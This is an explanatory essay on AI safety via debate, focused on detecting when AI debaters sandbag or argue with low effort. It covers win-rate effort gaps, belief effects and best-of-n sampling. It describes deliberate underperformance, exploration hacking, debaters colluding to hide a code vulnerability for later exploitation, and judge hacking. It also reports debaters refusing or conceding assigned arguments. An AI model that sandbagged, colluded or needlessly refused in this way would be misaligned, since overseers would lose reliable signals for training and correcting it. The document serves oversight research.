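# Detecting sandbagging and low effort by AI debaters

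## What does it mean for an AI debater to hold back, and why does it matter?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. Developers can act on the verdict directly or use it as the reward when they train the debaters. They hope that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still tell which of two expert arguments holds up against criticism. This depends on both debaters making roughly the best arguments they can, because the judge sees only the arguments they choose to make.

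Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement changes the judge's mind, and the debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that it expects would change it again.

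The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents that could see a digit took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six pixels and the agent arguing for a false digit committed to that digit in advance.

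Later researchers varied the roles. In proposer-critic debate, one system gives an answer and the other attacks it. Many papers still call the two Alice and Bob. Other experiments assign each debater a side to defend, whether or not it believes that side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made their models argue for the right answer exactly half of the time.

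### From verdict to reward

To train debaters, developers turn the judge's verdict into a numerical reward. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled an AI judge eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward r was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, which is strategically the same as the zero-sum game of 2018. A single model played both roles under different prompts and learned from both, which is called self-play.

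A developer who uses debate as a training signal may not run any debates after training ends. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the August 2026 Google DeepMind post that accompanied the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. Bob's role is to make the reward accurate, and they consider it acceptable for him to lie as long as he looks for flaws as aggressively as possible.

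Debate can also be used outside training, with debaters arguing about a live answer and someone relying on the verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this form without training the debaters. They asked whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers as correct or incorrect. A low-effort critic does damage in both settings. Someone accepts a wrong answer at the time of use, while in training the proposer collects reward for flawed answers and learns to produce more of them.

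### Why the method depends on effort

A debate can be short because it follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can guess which of two professionals is stronger by watching a single game, without being able to assess the moves. The guess is reasonable because both professionals were playing to win. If Bob had known about the expedited passport and kept quiet, the judge would have chosen Alaska based on a transcript that contained no false statement.

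The same point has a compact mathematical form. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge accepts answer x to question q after hearing reply y. In a two-step debate, Irving and colleagues take Alice to have a winning answer when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. No judge hears every possible reply. Bob's one reply can stand in for all of them only if it is the most damaging one available. If he always offers the same formality y₀, the condition shrinks to ∃x H(q, x, y₀) = 1, which describes a single system searching for anything the judge will accept. Debate was supposed to improve on exactly that situation.

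Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who favour debate, write that even in theory it gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are "trying as hard as they can to win the debate". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use debate training to argue that a deployed system is safe. Its central claim is that such training can put an upper bound on the share of misaligned outputs, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training.

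### What a silent critic is worth

A judge learns much of what a debate can teach from objections that nobody raised. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing it, so if he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she told the truth. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues built this inference into the rules for debates between people at OpenAI in late 2019, which they describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. If the debaters had conceded every objection and rounds remained, the judge was to assume that no other obvious objection would have succeeded. The rules also told the judge that both players were trying their best.

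An invented example shows how much that last instruction matters. A critic reviews 200 answers, 100 of them flawed. At full effort, it finds 90% of the flaws and never objects to a sound answer, so it objects to 90 answers and stays silent on 110, of which 10 are flawed. An unchallenged answer therefore has about a 9% chance of being flawed, down from 50% before the review. If the critic is instead idle half the time, at random, it catches 45 flaws, misses 55, and stays silent on 155 answers. An unchallenged answer then has about a 35% chance of being flawed. A judge who still assumes 9% will be wrong about unchallenged answers almost four times as often as expected.

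Counting objections may not expose the problem. The half-idle critic objects 45 times in 200 debates, but so does a diligent critic that faces only 50 flawed answers. When the diligent critic stays silent, the chance of a flaw is about 3%. An overseer who does not already know how many answers are flawed cannot tell the two critics apart from the count alone.

Selective idleness is even harder to notice. Suppose the critic works at full strength except on one subject, where it never objects. That subject accounts for 20 of the 200 answers and 10 of the flaws. The total number of objections falls only from 90 to 81, but an answer on that subject that draws no objection still has a 50% chance of being flawed, the same as before the debate.

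### What the reward should do

The argument for expecting debaters to make an effort is that debate is a constant-sum game, so they can't both score higher by going easy. If Bob leaves out an argument that would cut the votes against him from six to two, he loses half a point and Alice gains it. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own), both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for whatever the other had missed. They made this conditional on lying to a judge being harder than refuting a lie, and on training getting close to such an equilibrium.

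Training may not teach a debater to argue as well as it can, because reinforcement learning strengthens only the moves that a model tries. A debater can avoid an argument that would be well rewarded so consistently that training never reinforces it, a strategy known as exploration hacking. Two debaters may also collude. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a coalition of misaligned models that systematically avoid exploring valid counter-arguments.

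### Five ways to lose

Suppose a critic argues that a program contains a bug, and the judge rules for the proposer.

The critic may have lost because the program is correct. In that case, it had the weaker side and should have lost no matter how hard it worked. Judges assume this explanation by default, and the value of debate depends on it being right.

There may also be a bug that the critic lacks the ability to find. Barnes and colleagues encountered a difficult version of this problem, in which a dishonest debater can make an argument so large that an honest opponent knows it has a flaw but cannot locate it. Under their rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show the flaw, so the dishonest side won.

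A capable critic may make little effort without planning to. Its prompt may have asked for brevity, or earlier training may have made it agreeable. Honesty training can have the same effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. In the Google DeepMind runs, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. Irving and colleagues foresaw that, later in training, two agents that had both learned to be honest could lose the ability to point out lies. Brown, Kirch and colleagues, in an analysis of how reinforcement learning removes unwanted behaviour, argue that such behaviour can survive because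 of flaws in the training set-up, without any strategic effort by the model.

Sandbagging is holding back deliberately, as when a critic finds a bug and conceals it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* uses the word for intentional underperformance by a misaligned model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* treats it as a threat to capability testing, because a model that underperforms in a test can lead to a wrong decision about its safety. Brown and colleagues give the example of an AI debater that could collude with its opponent to hide a vulnerability in code because it means to exploit that vulnerability later.

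Sandbagging and ordinary low effort are distinct in principle but hard to tell apart in practice. In a companion set of experiments, Brown, Kirch and colleagues fine-tuned a critic to defer to false answers about health, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked directly. Such a critic has the knowledge but does not use it. The judge sees the same text whether the critic is withholding the answer on purpose or merely has a habit of agreeing.

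Finally, the critic may have named the bug and its line, and the judge may still have ruled wrongly. The judge may have misunderstood a sound objection, or the proposer may have won by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's errors instead of arguing better.

Several of these causes can act at once, and experiments do not always separate them. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge models on programming and logic problems. Debate beat a one-sided presentation by the proposer for three pairings and made no difference for the other two, where the critic was not measurably better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's disagreement as testimony. Because weak critics and credulous judges occurred together, the experiment cannot show how much harm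 each did alone.

### The effort gap

Overseers can measure how much a debater holds back by comparing two win rates. They keep the question, the side, the opponent and the judge fixed, and run the debate many times. W is the fraction of debates the debater wins when it argues as it ordinarily does. W* is the highest fraction that overseers can get the same model to win with a stated budget of prompting, sampling or further training. The effort gap is W* − W.

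W measures how often the debater persuades this particular judge, not the merit of its case. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic won on almost all prompts by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The same debaters can also produce different results with different judges. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% and that of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

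With that caution in place, the debater's loss rate splits into two parts:

1 − W = (1 − W*) + (W* − W).

Suppose a critic wins 30% of its debates, and the best that overseers can elicit from it is 45%. It loses 70 of every 100 debates, but would lose 55 at its elicited best. The difference of 15 losses is the effort gap. Because these are rates over many debates, they can't be used to identify which debates the critic could have won.

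The term 1 − W* combines the weakness of the debater's side, the limits of the model's ability and the judge's errors. A critic attacking a flawless program may therefore have the same W* as one facing a poor judge. The effort gap combines ordinary low effort with sandbagging, so a gap of 15 points does not show whether the debater held back deliberately.

Holding the opponent fixed matters because in self-play the two rewards sum to one whether both copies try hard or neither does, so the win rate can stay steady even if effort collapses on both sides. Kenton and colleagues faced a related difficulty in checking whether their debaters were still learning, and they matched each debater against opponents from earlier and later points in training.

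The size of the effort gap also depends on how well the overseers elicit the model's abilities. W* is the best performance they found, which may be below the model's best, so a gap near zero could mean that the model tried its hardest or that the elicitation was weak. Redwood Research distinguishes models that hide an ability from models that deliberately fail to acquire one, and the second kind makes this problem worse. A critic that avoided learning to find a certain kind of bug cannot find it now, however it is prompted, so the resulting losses count toward 1 − W* and look like honest inability. If the elicitation budget includes further training, some of these losses might move into the effort gap.

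The gap between W* and W can also overstate how much a debater held back. Overseers who search hard for a higher win rate may find that bold type, false certainty or length persuades the judge, and any of these can raise W* above W even if the debater had already made every sound argument it knew. A positive gap shows that the model could have persuaded this judge more often, but overseers need to read the arguments to find out whether it left out anything worth hearing.

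## Do AI debaters argue less well for a side they believe is false?

A debater may argue below its ability simply because it believes its assigned side is false. Such assignments are hard to avoid in debate, because when a question has one right answer, some debater must argue for a wrong one. Most developers also train their models to be honest, and arguing for a falsehood goes against that training. If disbelief weakens arguments, overseers will find models arguing below their ability without any plan to deceive.

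*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue less well for a side they believe is false, using questions of morality and opinion. Earlier experiments had counted a debater as honest whenever it argued for the answer marked correct. But a model that believes a false answer can defend it sincerely, and perhaps as well as its opponent defends the true one. The researchers therefore recorded each model's beliefs before any debate began.

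### Measuring what a debater believes

The researchers started with 300 questions, 250 about moral scenarios and 50 about contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and were told to take a clear stance. The researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question where at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

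A consistent answer is only indirect evidence of belief, since a model may have learned to give that answer in training. Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak.

Next, they asked each model which side it would rather defend. Some prompts described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, would face a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that such a judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when the prompt did not describe the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference).

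The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality. Its instructions were to be objective.

### More wins for the believed side

Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, both wrote each round without seeing the other's argument for that round. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's latest argument. Every model debated every other model on all 145 questions, and in the simultaneous format each argued both sides.

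Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A debater rated D points above its opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88.3. The formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and o3 won 80% of the time.

To isolate the effect of belief, the researchers treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for what the model believed and the other against it. All four models had higher ratings on the side they believed. In sequential debates, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini. It was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4, which nearly matched o3 when it believed its side but fell well behind when it did not. In consultancy, where one model argues for one answer and the judge questions that model,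 models also won more often when they believed their side.

These results do not establish that the models argued worse for the side they disbelieved. The reported significance tests show that some models beat others, but they do not test the gap between believed and disbelieved sides. The judge, Haiku, also had strong preferences, choosing the same side across repeated debates on the same question 84.5% of the time in the simultaneous format and 85.9% in the sequential one, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions.

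If Haiku shares many of the debaters' moral views, the side a debater believes will win more often even when the arguments are equally good. For example, suppose a judge picks the side it favours 85% of the time, and a debater agrees with the judge on 70% of questions. The debater will win 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of debates when it argues for what it believes and 36% when it argues against it, even if it tries equally hard in both cases.

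Later experiments by Carro and colleagues (2026) suggest that a judge's opinions can strongly affect its verdicts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each topic before it judged the debates. It chose the true side 93.4% of the time when the belief was true and 8.1% of the time when the belief was false.

Speaking order affected the results too. In the 2025 sequential debates, each pair of models met 290 times and took turns going first, so without an order effect the second speaker should have won about 145 debates. The second speaker won significantly more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. It gets an extra chance to reply and the last word, so some of its advantage may come from better-informed arguments and some from the judge's bias. Either way, overseers who compare a debater's ordinary win rate with its best win rate have to keep the speaking order fixed.

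### Higher ratings for the disbelieved side

Another result from the same study seems to suggest the opposite. Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to compare pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for the side the model believed and one against it. They took three arguments per side, one from each round, and did not tell GPT-5-chat which model had written them or what that model believed.

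GPT-5-chat more often judged the arguments against the debater's belief to be more relevant, clearer and better in their use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When asked which argument was less attacking, it chose the one against the debater's belief 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027), so debaters were slightly more combative when they disagreed with their side.

Both results can be true because a verdict depends partly on what the judge believed before the debate. Suppose a judge begins at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the side a debater believes. An argument for that side doubles the odds, and a better argument against it divides them by three. The odds end at 4 × 2 ÷ 3, or about 2.7 to 1, so the judge still favours the side with the weaker argument.

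The two tests also used different judges and material. Haiku read whole debates, while GPT-5-chat read single arguments from them and did not have to say which was more convincing. Carro and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. Lying is mentally demanding for people and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts, which readers may mistake for better ones. They say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems, and their experiment did not test it.

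This conflict is a serious problem for measuring effort, because quality ratings suggest that these models worked harder when they disagreed with their side, while win rates suggest the opposite. Ratings also have a more basic limit, since raters see only what a debater wrote and cannot penalize it for leaving out an argument. A critic that knows of a security hole in a program could instead submit a clear, relevant and well-documented complaint about slow code, and score well on all three measures.

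Ratings would be more useful if overseers compared two arguments by the same model for the same side, one written as usual and one written after the model was told to do its best work. A difference in ratings could not then be due to whether the model believes that side, although it could still be due to length or polish.

### Win rates on true and false sides

Other experiments used questions with known answers and measured how often the true side won. When one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the true side's win rate.

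The older studies mostly used a reading test in which debaters could read a short story but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used models derived from Claude 2. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for its main results. Among the newer studies, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people's judgments of claims about COVID-19.

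| Study | Year | Judge | Chose the true side without a debate | Chose the true side after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | 2023 | Trained Claude 2 model | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | People | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | People | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
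| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The true side usually wins, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. In the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the false side won 4% of debates when Gemini 3 Flash judged and more than half when the much smaller Gemma model did. Nobody told the debaters what the judge believed, so a change in their effort is unlikely to explain the difference. Radhakrishnan likewise found that training the judge raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% across the same range of debaters.

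Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 versions of four language models and gave each version separate Elo ratings for arguing the true side and the false side. Debaters were more persuasive on the true side, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. According to the same paper, Michael and colleagues found no positive results in 2023 with language-model debaters on this reading task. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later trained a small Llama 3 model to win such debates, and the true side's win rate rose by four percentage points.

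To rank debaters fairly, researchers usually have each one argue both sides and average its win rates. A model that wins 90% of debates on true sides and 10% on false ones has the same 50% average as a model that wins 60% on true sides and 40% on false ones, so anyone looking for low effort needs the two win rates separately.

Elasky and colleagues found a related difference in the three pairings where adding a critic helped. Judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but rejected right answers about as often as before. This would fit critics that argue well against wrong answers and have little to say against right ones. It would also fit critics that could have persuaded judges to reject more right answers but held back.

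### Why a lower win rate on the false side is ambiguous

Debate is supposed to favour the truth. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the idea that the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments. In one example, a politician hears two economists who each cite countries as evidence, and announces that countries with seven letters in their names will count for more. This arbitrary rule still helps the economist with more examples, because that economist is more likely to have one that fits.

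Suppose, for illustration, that each example has a 10% chance of fitting. An economist with 20 examples will have at least one that fits 88% of the time, and an economist with five will have one 41% of the time, even if both search their lists with equal care.

Theorists have designed debates that give the truth a much stronger advantage. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and Bob looks for a faulty one. If the original claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, whatever Alice does. If it is true, Alice can always win by breaking every claim down correctly. In this game, a debater on the false side should lose nearly every time, even at full effort.

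A model that wins 75% of its debates on true sides and 25% on false ones may be trying equally hard on both, or it may be giving up on false sides that it could have defended better. The 50-point difference is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires tests that compare the losing argument with a stronger one for the same side.

Debaters also argue poorly for the true side. Khan and colleagues examined the 12% of debates in which their human judges chose wrongly. In 67% of these, the debater on the true side had used its evidence badly, often by missing a quotation that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to its opponent. These debaters were defending the true answer and had access to the full story, so an overseer who looks for weak arguments only on false sides will miss many of them.

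### Honesty training, refusal and concession

Low effort is sometimes obvious. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which they called a self-defeating bias. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, a debater might argue for the wrong answer and then point out the error it had planted in its own reasoning. The problem was smaller with long stories, because they contained passages that could make a wrong answer look plausible. Radhakrishnan listed refusing to argue for the incorrect answer among the main failures that the Anthropic experiments had to avoid.

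When Khan and colleagues reworded part of a prompt for models arguing without an opponent, the models conceded on an additional 3% of all questions. Debaters also conceded more often when a second model criticised a draft and asked for improvements, because a debater on the wrong side sometimes could not make the requested changes. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument. The researchers reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer, telling the debater not to concede and letting it ignore criticism that would damage its case.

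They attribute the concessions to honesty training, which is reasonable, but they did not compare otherwise identical models with and without it. When models argued without an opponent, selecting the most persuasive of several drafts helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. They suggest that honesty-trained models begin with poor arguments for falsehoods, and that selection lets them try deceptive ones. In two-sided debates, however, the true side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, so this explanation does not straightforwardly apply there.

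In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues used prompts that forbade debaters to concede or abandon their stance. Any gap they measured between believed and disbelieved sides therefore appeared even though they had banned the most obvious form of giving up.

### When a debater should concede

Concessions can make a debate look more successful than it is. If a model always concedes when it is assigned the wrong side, the judge will be right every time but will learn only what the model already believed. Suppose the model is right about 80% of questions and concedes whenever it disbelieves its side. The judge will be right 80% of the time, the same as someone who asks the model for the answer, and wrong on the other 20%, where the model concedes the true side.

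A debater assigned a side it believes is false should still argue for it, because the debater may be wrong and the judge needs to hear the best case for that side. It can do this without inventing evidence, and the judge should know that the side was assigned.

A critic, by contrast, gives the judge accurate information by conceding when it has searched thoroughly and found no flaws. Forcing it to object would add invented flaws to the debate.

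The effort gap is misleading in this case. Suppose a critic concedes that each of 100 sound answers is correct, but a determined attack would have led a fallible judge to reject 10 of them. The effort gap is then 10 percentage points, even though all 10 additional wins would have been wrong verdicts. Overseers can tell that this gap is harmless only if they know that the answers were sound, and they usually do not know this for the questions on which they need debate.

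## Can repeated sampling show how good a case the debater could have made?

The simplest way to look for a stronger argument for the same side is to ask the debater again. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different speech each time. Overseers can draw n speeches, have a judge score them and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. If the kept speeches win many more debates than ordinary ones, the debater was able to argue more persuasively than it usually does.

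### Measuring the uplift

To use best-of-n as a yardstick for effort, overseers would take these steps:

1. Fix the question, the assigned side, the opponent, the judge, the speaking order and the word limit.
2. Draw n speeches from the debater.
3. Have a selecting judge score each speech, and keep the best.
4. Put the kept speech into the debate and score it with fresh judgements or, better, with a second judge that took no part in the selection.
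5. Repeat this over many questions for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plot the win rate W(n) against n.

W(1) is the debater's ordinary win rate, so the uplift W(n) − W(1) is the effort gap for a budget of n samples.

Step 4 calls for fresh judgements because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a critic writes 16 equally good speeches, each of which would persuade an AI judge half of the time, and overseers sample the judge eight times on each speech. The highest-scoring speech will receive about 6.4 of eight votes on average, or 80%. Reporting that figure would imply an uplift of 30 percentage points when there is none. New votes on the same speech would average 50%.

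Real speeches do differ in quality, so some of the apparent gain is usually genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem for reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences. If the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected quality of a speech with score s is

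E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When noise varies as much as quality does, a speech that scores 20 points above average is really only 10 points better.

Collecting new votes from the same judge corrects for random error but not for the judge's preferences. A judge that favors long speeches will favor them again, so using a second judge is better.

Overseers also learn little from seeing the kept speech usually outscore a new draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the best of n samples outscores a new one at most n/(n + 1) of the time when the selecting judge scores both. For n = 16 that limit is 94%, and the actual rate is close to it whenever the model rarely repeats itself. The rate is just as high whether the 16 speeches differ trivially or enormously.

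### Why the opponent has to stay the same

Suppose two copies of a model debate each other and both stop looking for flaws, which lowers each copy's rating by 100 Elo points. Averaged over the two sides, each copy still wins half of its debates. Against an opponent that had kept its original strength, the weakened model's win rate would fall from 50% to 36%. The win rate may also fail to show the gain from best-of-n if overseers select speeches for both sides at once, because both sides improve.

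Keeping the opponent fixed means using the same model with the same prompt and settings. The opponent's replies can still vary, since it has to answer whatever the debater says. An earlier or later version of the debater can be the opponent, as long as every speech being compared faces the same version.

The opponent should also be beatable, but not so weak that it almost always loses. If a critic already wins 97% of its debates, repeated sampling can raise its win rate by at most three percentage points, however much it is holding back. A credulous judge causes the same problem. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael criticised the AI judge that Khan and colleagues had used because, when a model argued without an opponent, the judge accepted its argument about 90% of the time.

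### How rare an argument can sampling find?

If an argument appears in each speech with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent speeches contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Overseers who sample 100 speeches have a 63% chance of seeing an argument that the debater makes once in 100 speeches, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that it makes once in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing an argument that appears in a given speech with probability p, they need to sample roughly 3/p speeches, which is 300 in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

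Consider a critic whose ordinary speeches win 30% of the time. It also knows of a devastating objection that would win 90% of the time, but it raises this objection in only one speech in 10,000. If the selecting judge always recognises the objection when it appears, the results look like this:

| Speeches drawn | Chance that the objection appears | Win rate of the kept speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 30.0% |
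| 16 | 0.16% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 30.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 67.9% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 87.0% |

Overseers who stopped at 100 samples would see a flat line and might conclude that the critic could not do better. Beirami and colleagues constructed a similar case in which the best of five possible outputs had a probability of one in 10,000. The effect of selection levelled off early and began to grow again only when the number of samples reached about 10,000.

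A flat curve up to n = 100 is good evidence that no argument the debater makes in more than about 3% of its speeches would have moved this judge against this opponent. Overseers can learn almost nothing from it about arguments the debater hardly ever makes.

This is a serious weakness when trying to catch sandbagging. Sampling will expose a careless critic, which finds a bug in some speeches and misses it in others, but a critic that deliberately conceals the bug can do so in all 100. A separate, trusted model would not be concealing the bug in its samples. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched depends on an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that training has not left well-rewarded strategies untried, and a flat curve cannot provide that evidence.

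### How far selection moves the debater

The same limit follows from a formula for what best-of-n does to a model. Let π(y) be the probability that the debater writes speech y in one draw. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two speeches have exactly the same score, Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n returns y with probability

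πₙ(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats y, and the second removes the cases in which y was not drawn. Because F(y) − F⁻(y) = π(y), the result cannot exceed n × π(y). Best-of-100 sampling can therefore raise the chance of producing a one-in-a-million speech to at most one in 10,000.

Researchers usually summarise the total change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over the speeches that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is at most

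log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. Each further tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disproved that using a model with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound with a more general argument. The bound should be close to the true value for long speeches, which a model seldom repeats word for word.

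### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues used best-of-n in 2024 to produce debaters of different strengths for their reading test. At each turn, a debater wrote up to 32 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, estimated how likely it was to choose the debater's answer after reading each draft, and the draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. Both sides wrote simultaneously, so in place of the opponent's unwritten speech, the researchers used a stock sentence that asserted the opponent's answer without arguing for it. The draft that did best against this sentence may not be the one that would do best against a real reply.

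For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the choice of draft mattered a great deal. When GPT-4-Turbo both selected from 16 drafts and judged the debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat a copy of itself that wrote only one draft in 77.4% of debates. Judges that had not selected the drafts provide a better test. On the same transcripts, the win rate was 72.8% with Claude 2.1 as judge and 64.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. These rates may be lower because the selection favored drafts that suited GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was also worse at telling strong debaters from weak ones, which would shrink the advantage in any case.

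GPT-4-Turbo gained less from extra drafts. Its best-of-16 version beat its best-of-4 version 53.4% of the time but was about even with best-of-8 and best-of-32. The researchers also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the writing is, so the comparison is not quite clean. They used 0.4 for single drafts, 0.8 for two to 16 drafts and 1.0 for 32, and they suspected that 1.0 had made the drafts too varied. Overseers who want to measure effort should use one temperature throughout so that they don't mistake the effect of temperature for the effect of selection.

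This plateau was well below the best case the debaters could have made. The debaters that argued before human judges also chose the best of 16 drafts each turn, but most of those judges' errors still happened partly because the true side used evidence poorly. All the drafts for a turn can leave out the same thing.

Khan and colleagues also tried improving a draft through criticism. A second model with access to the story wrote up to 16 criticisms, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful, and the debater rewrote its argument. This generally improved on a single draft, but choosing among several drafts helped more. GPT-4-Turbo won 56.6% of debates when it chose among four drafts and its opponent, also GPT-4-Turbo, revised its argument using the best of 16 criticisms. Prompting with examples helped even less than criticism. Claude 2.1 improved slightly after seeing eight past debates and did worse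 with 32 than with none.

There is some evidence that selection found better arguments and not just more pleasing ones. In every model family, debaters that used selection or criticism included more quotations that matched the story exactly.

### Selecting at every stage of a debate

In 2026, the research organisation Arcadia Alignment extended best-of-n to whole debates to preview what debate training might do, using less compute than the training itself. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged.

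For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost roughly $500 a question, plus $3 for judging. The judge had to say whether the solution was correct, answering "yes" or "no". Its score J was the probability it gave "yes", divided by the combined probability of the two answers.

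The researchers then worked backwards through this tree of possible debates. Take the version without rebuttals. For each solution a, they ranked the 50 critiques from least to most damaging. A best-of-m critic picks the critique of rank r with probability

(r/50)^m − ((r − 1)/50)^m,

which is the earlier formula applied to a finite pool. Weighting the judge's scores by these probabilities gives Vₘ(a), the score that solution a can expect against a best-of-m critic. They ranked the 50 solutions by Vₘ(a) and used the same formula to find how often a best-of-n proposer would pick each one. Adding up the probabilities of the correct solutions gave the proposer's accuracy.

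As n and m grow, the procedure approaches

maxₐ min꜀ J(a, c),

the score of the solution that best survives its most damaging critique. This is a practical version of the condition that Irving and colleagues set for Alice, who needs an answer that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies.

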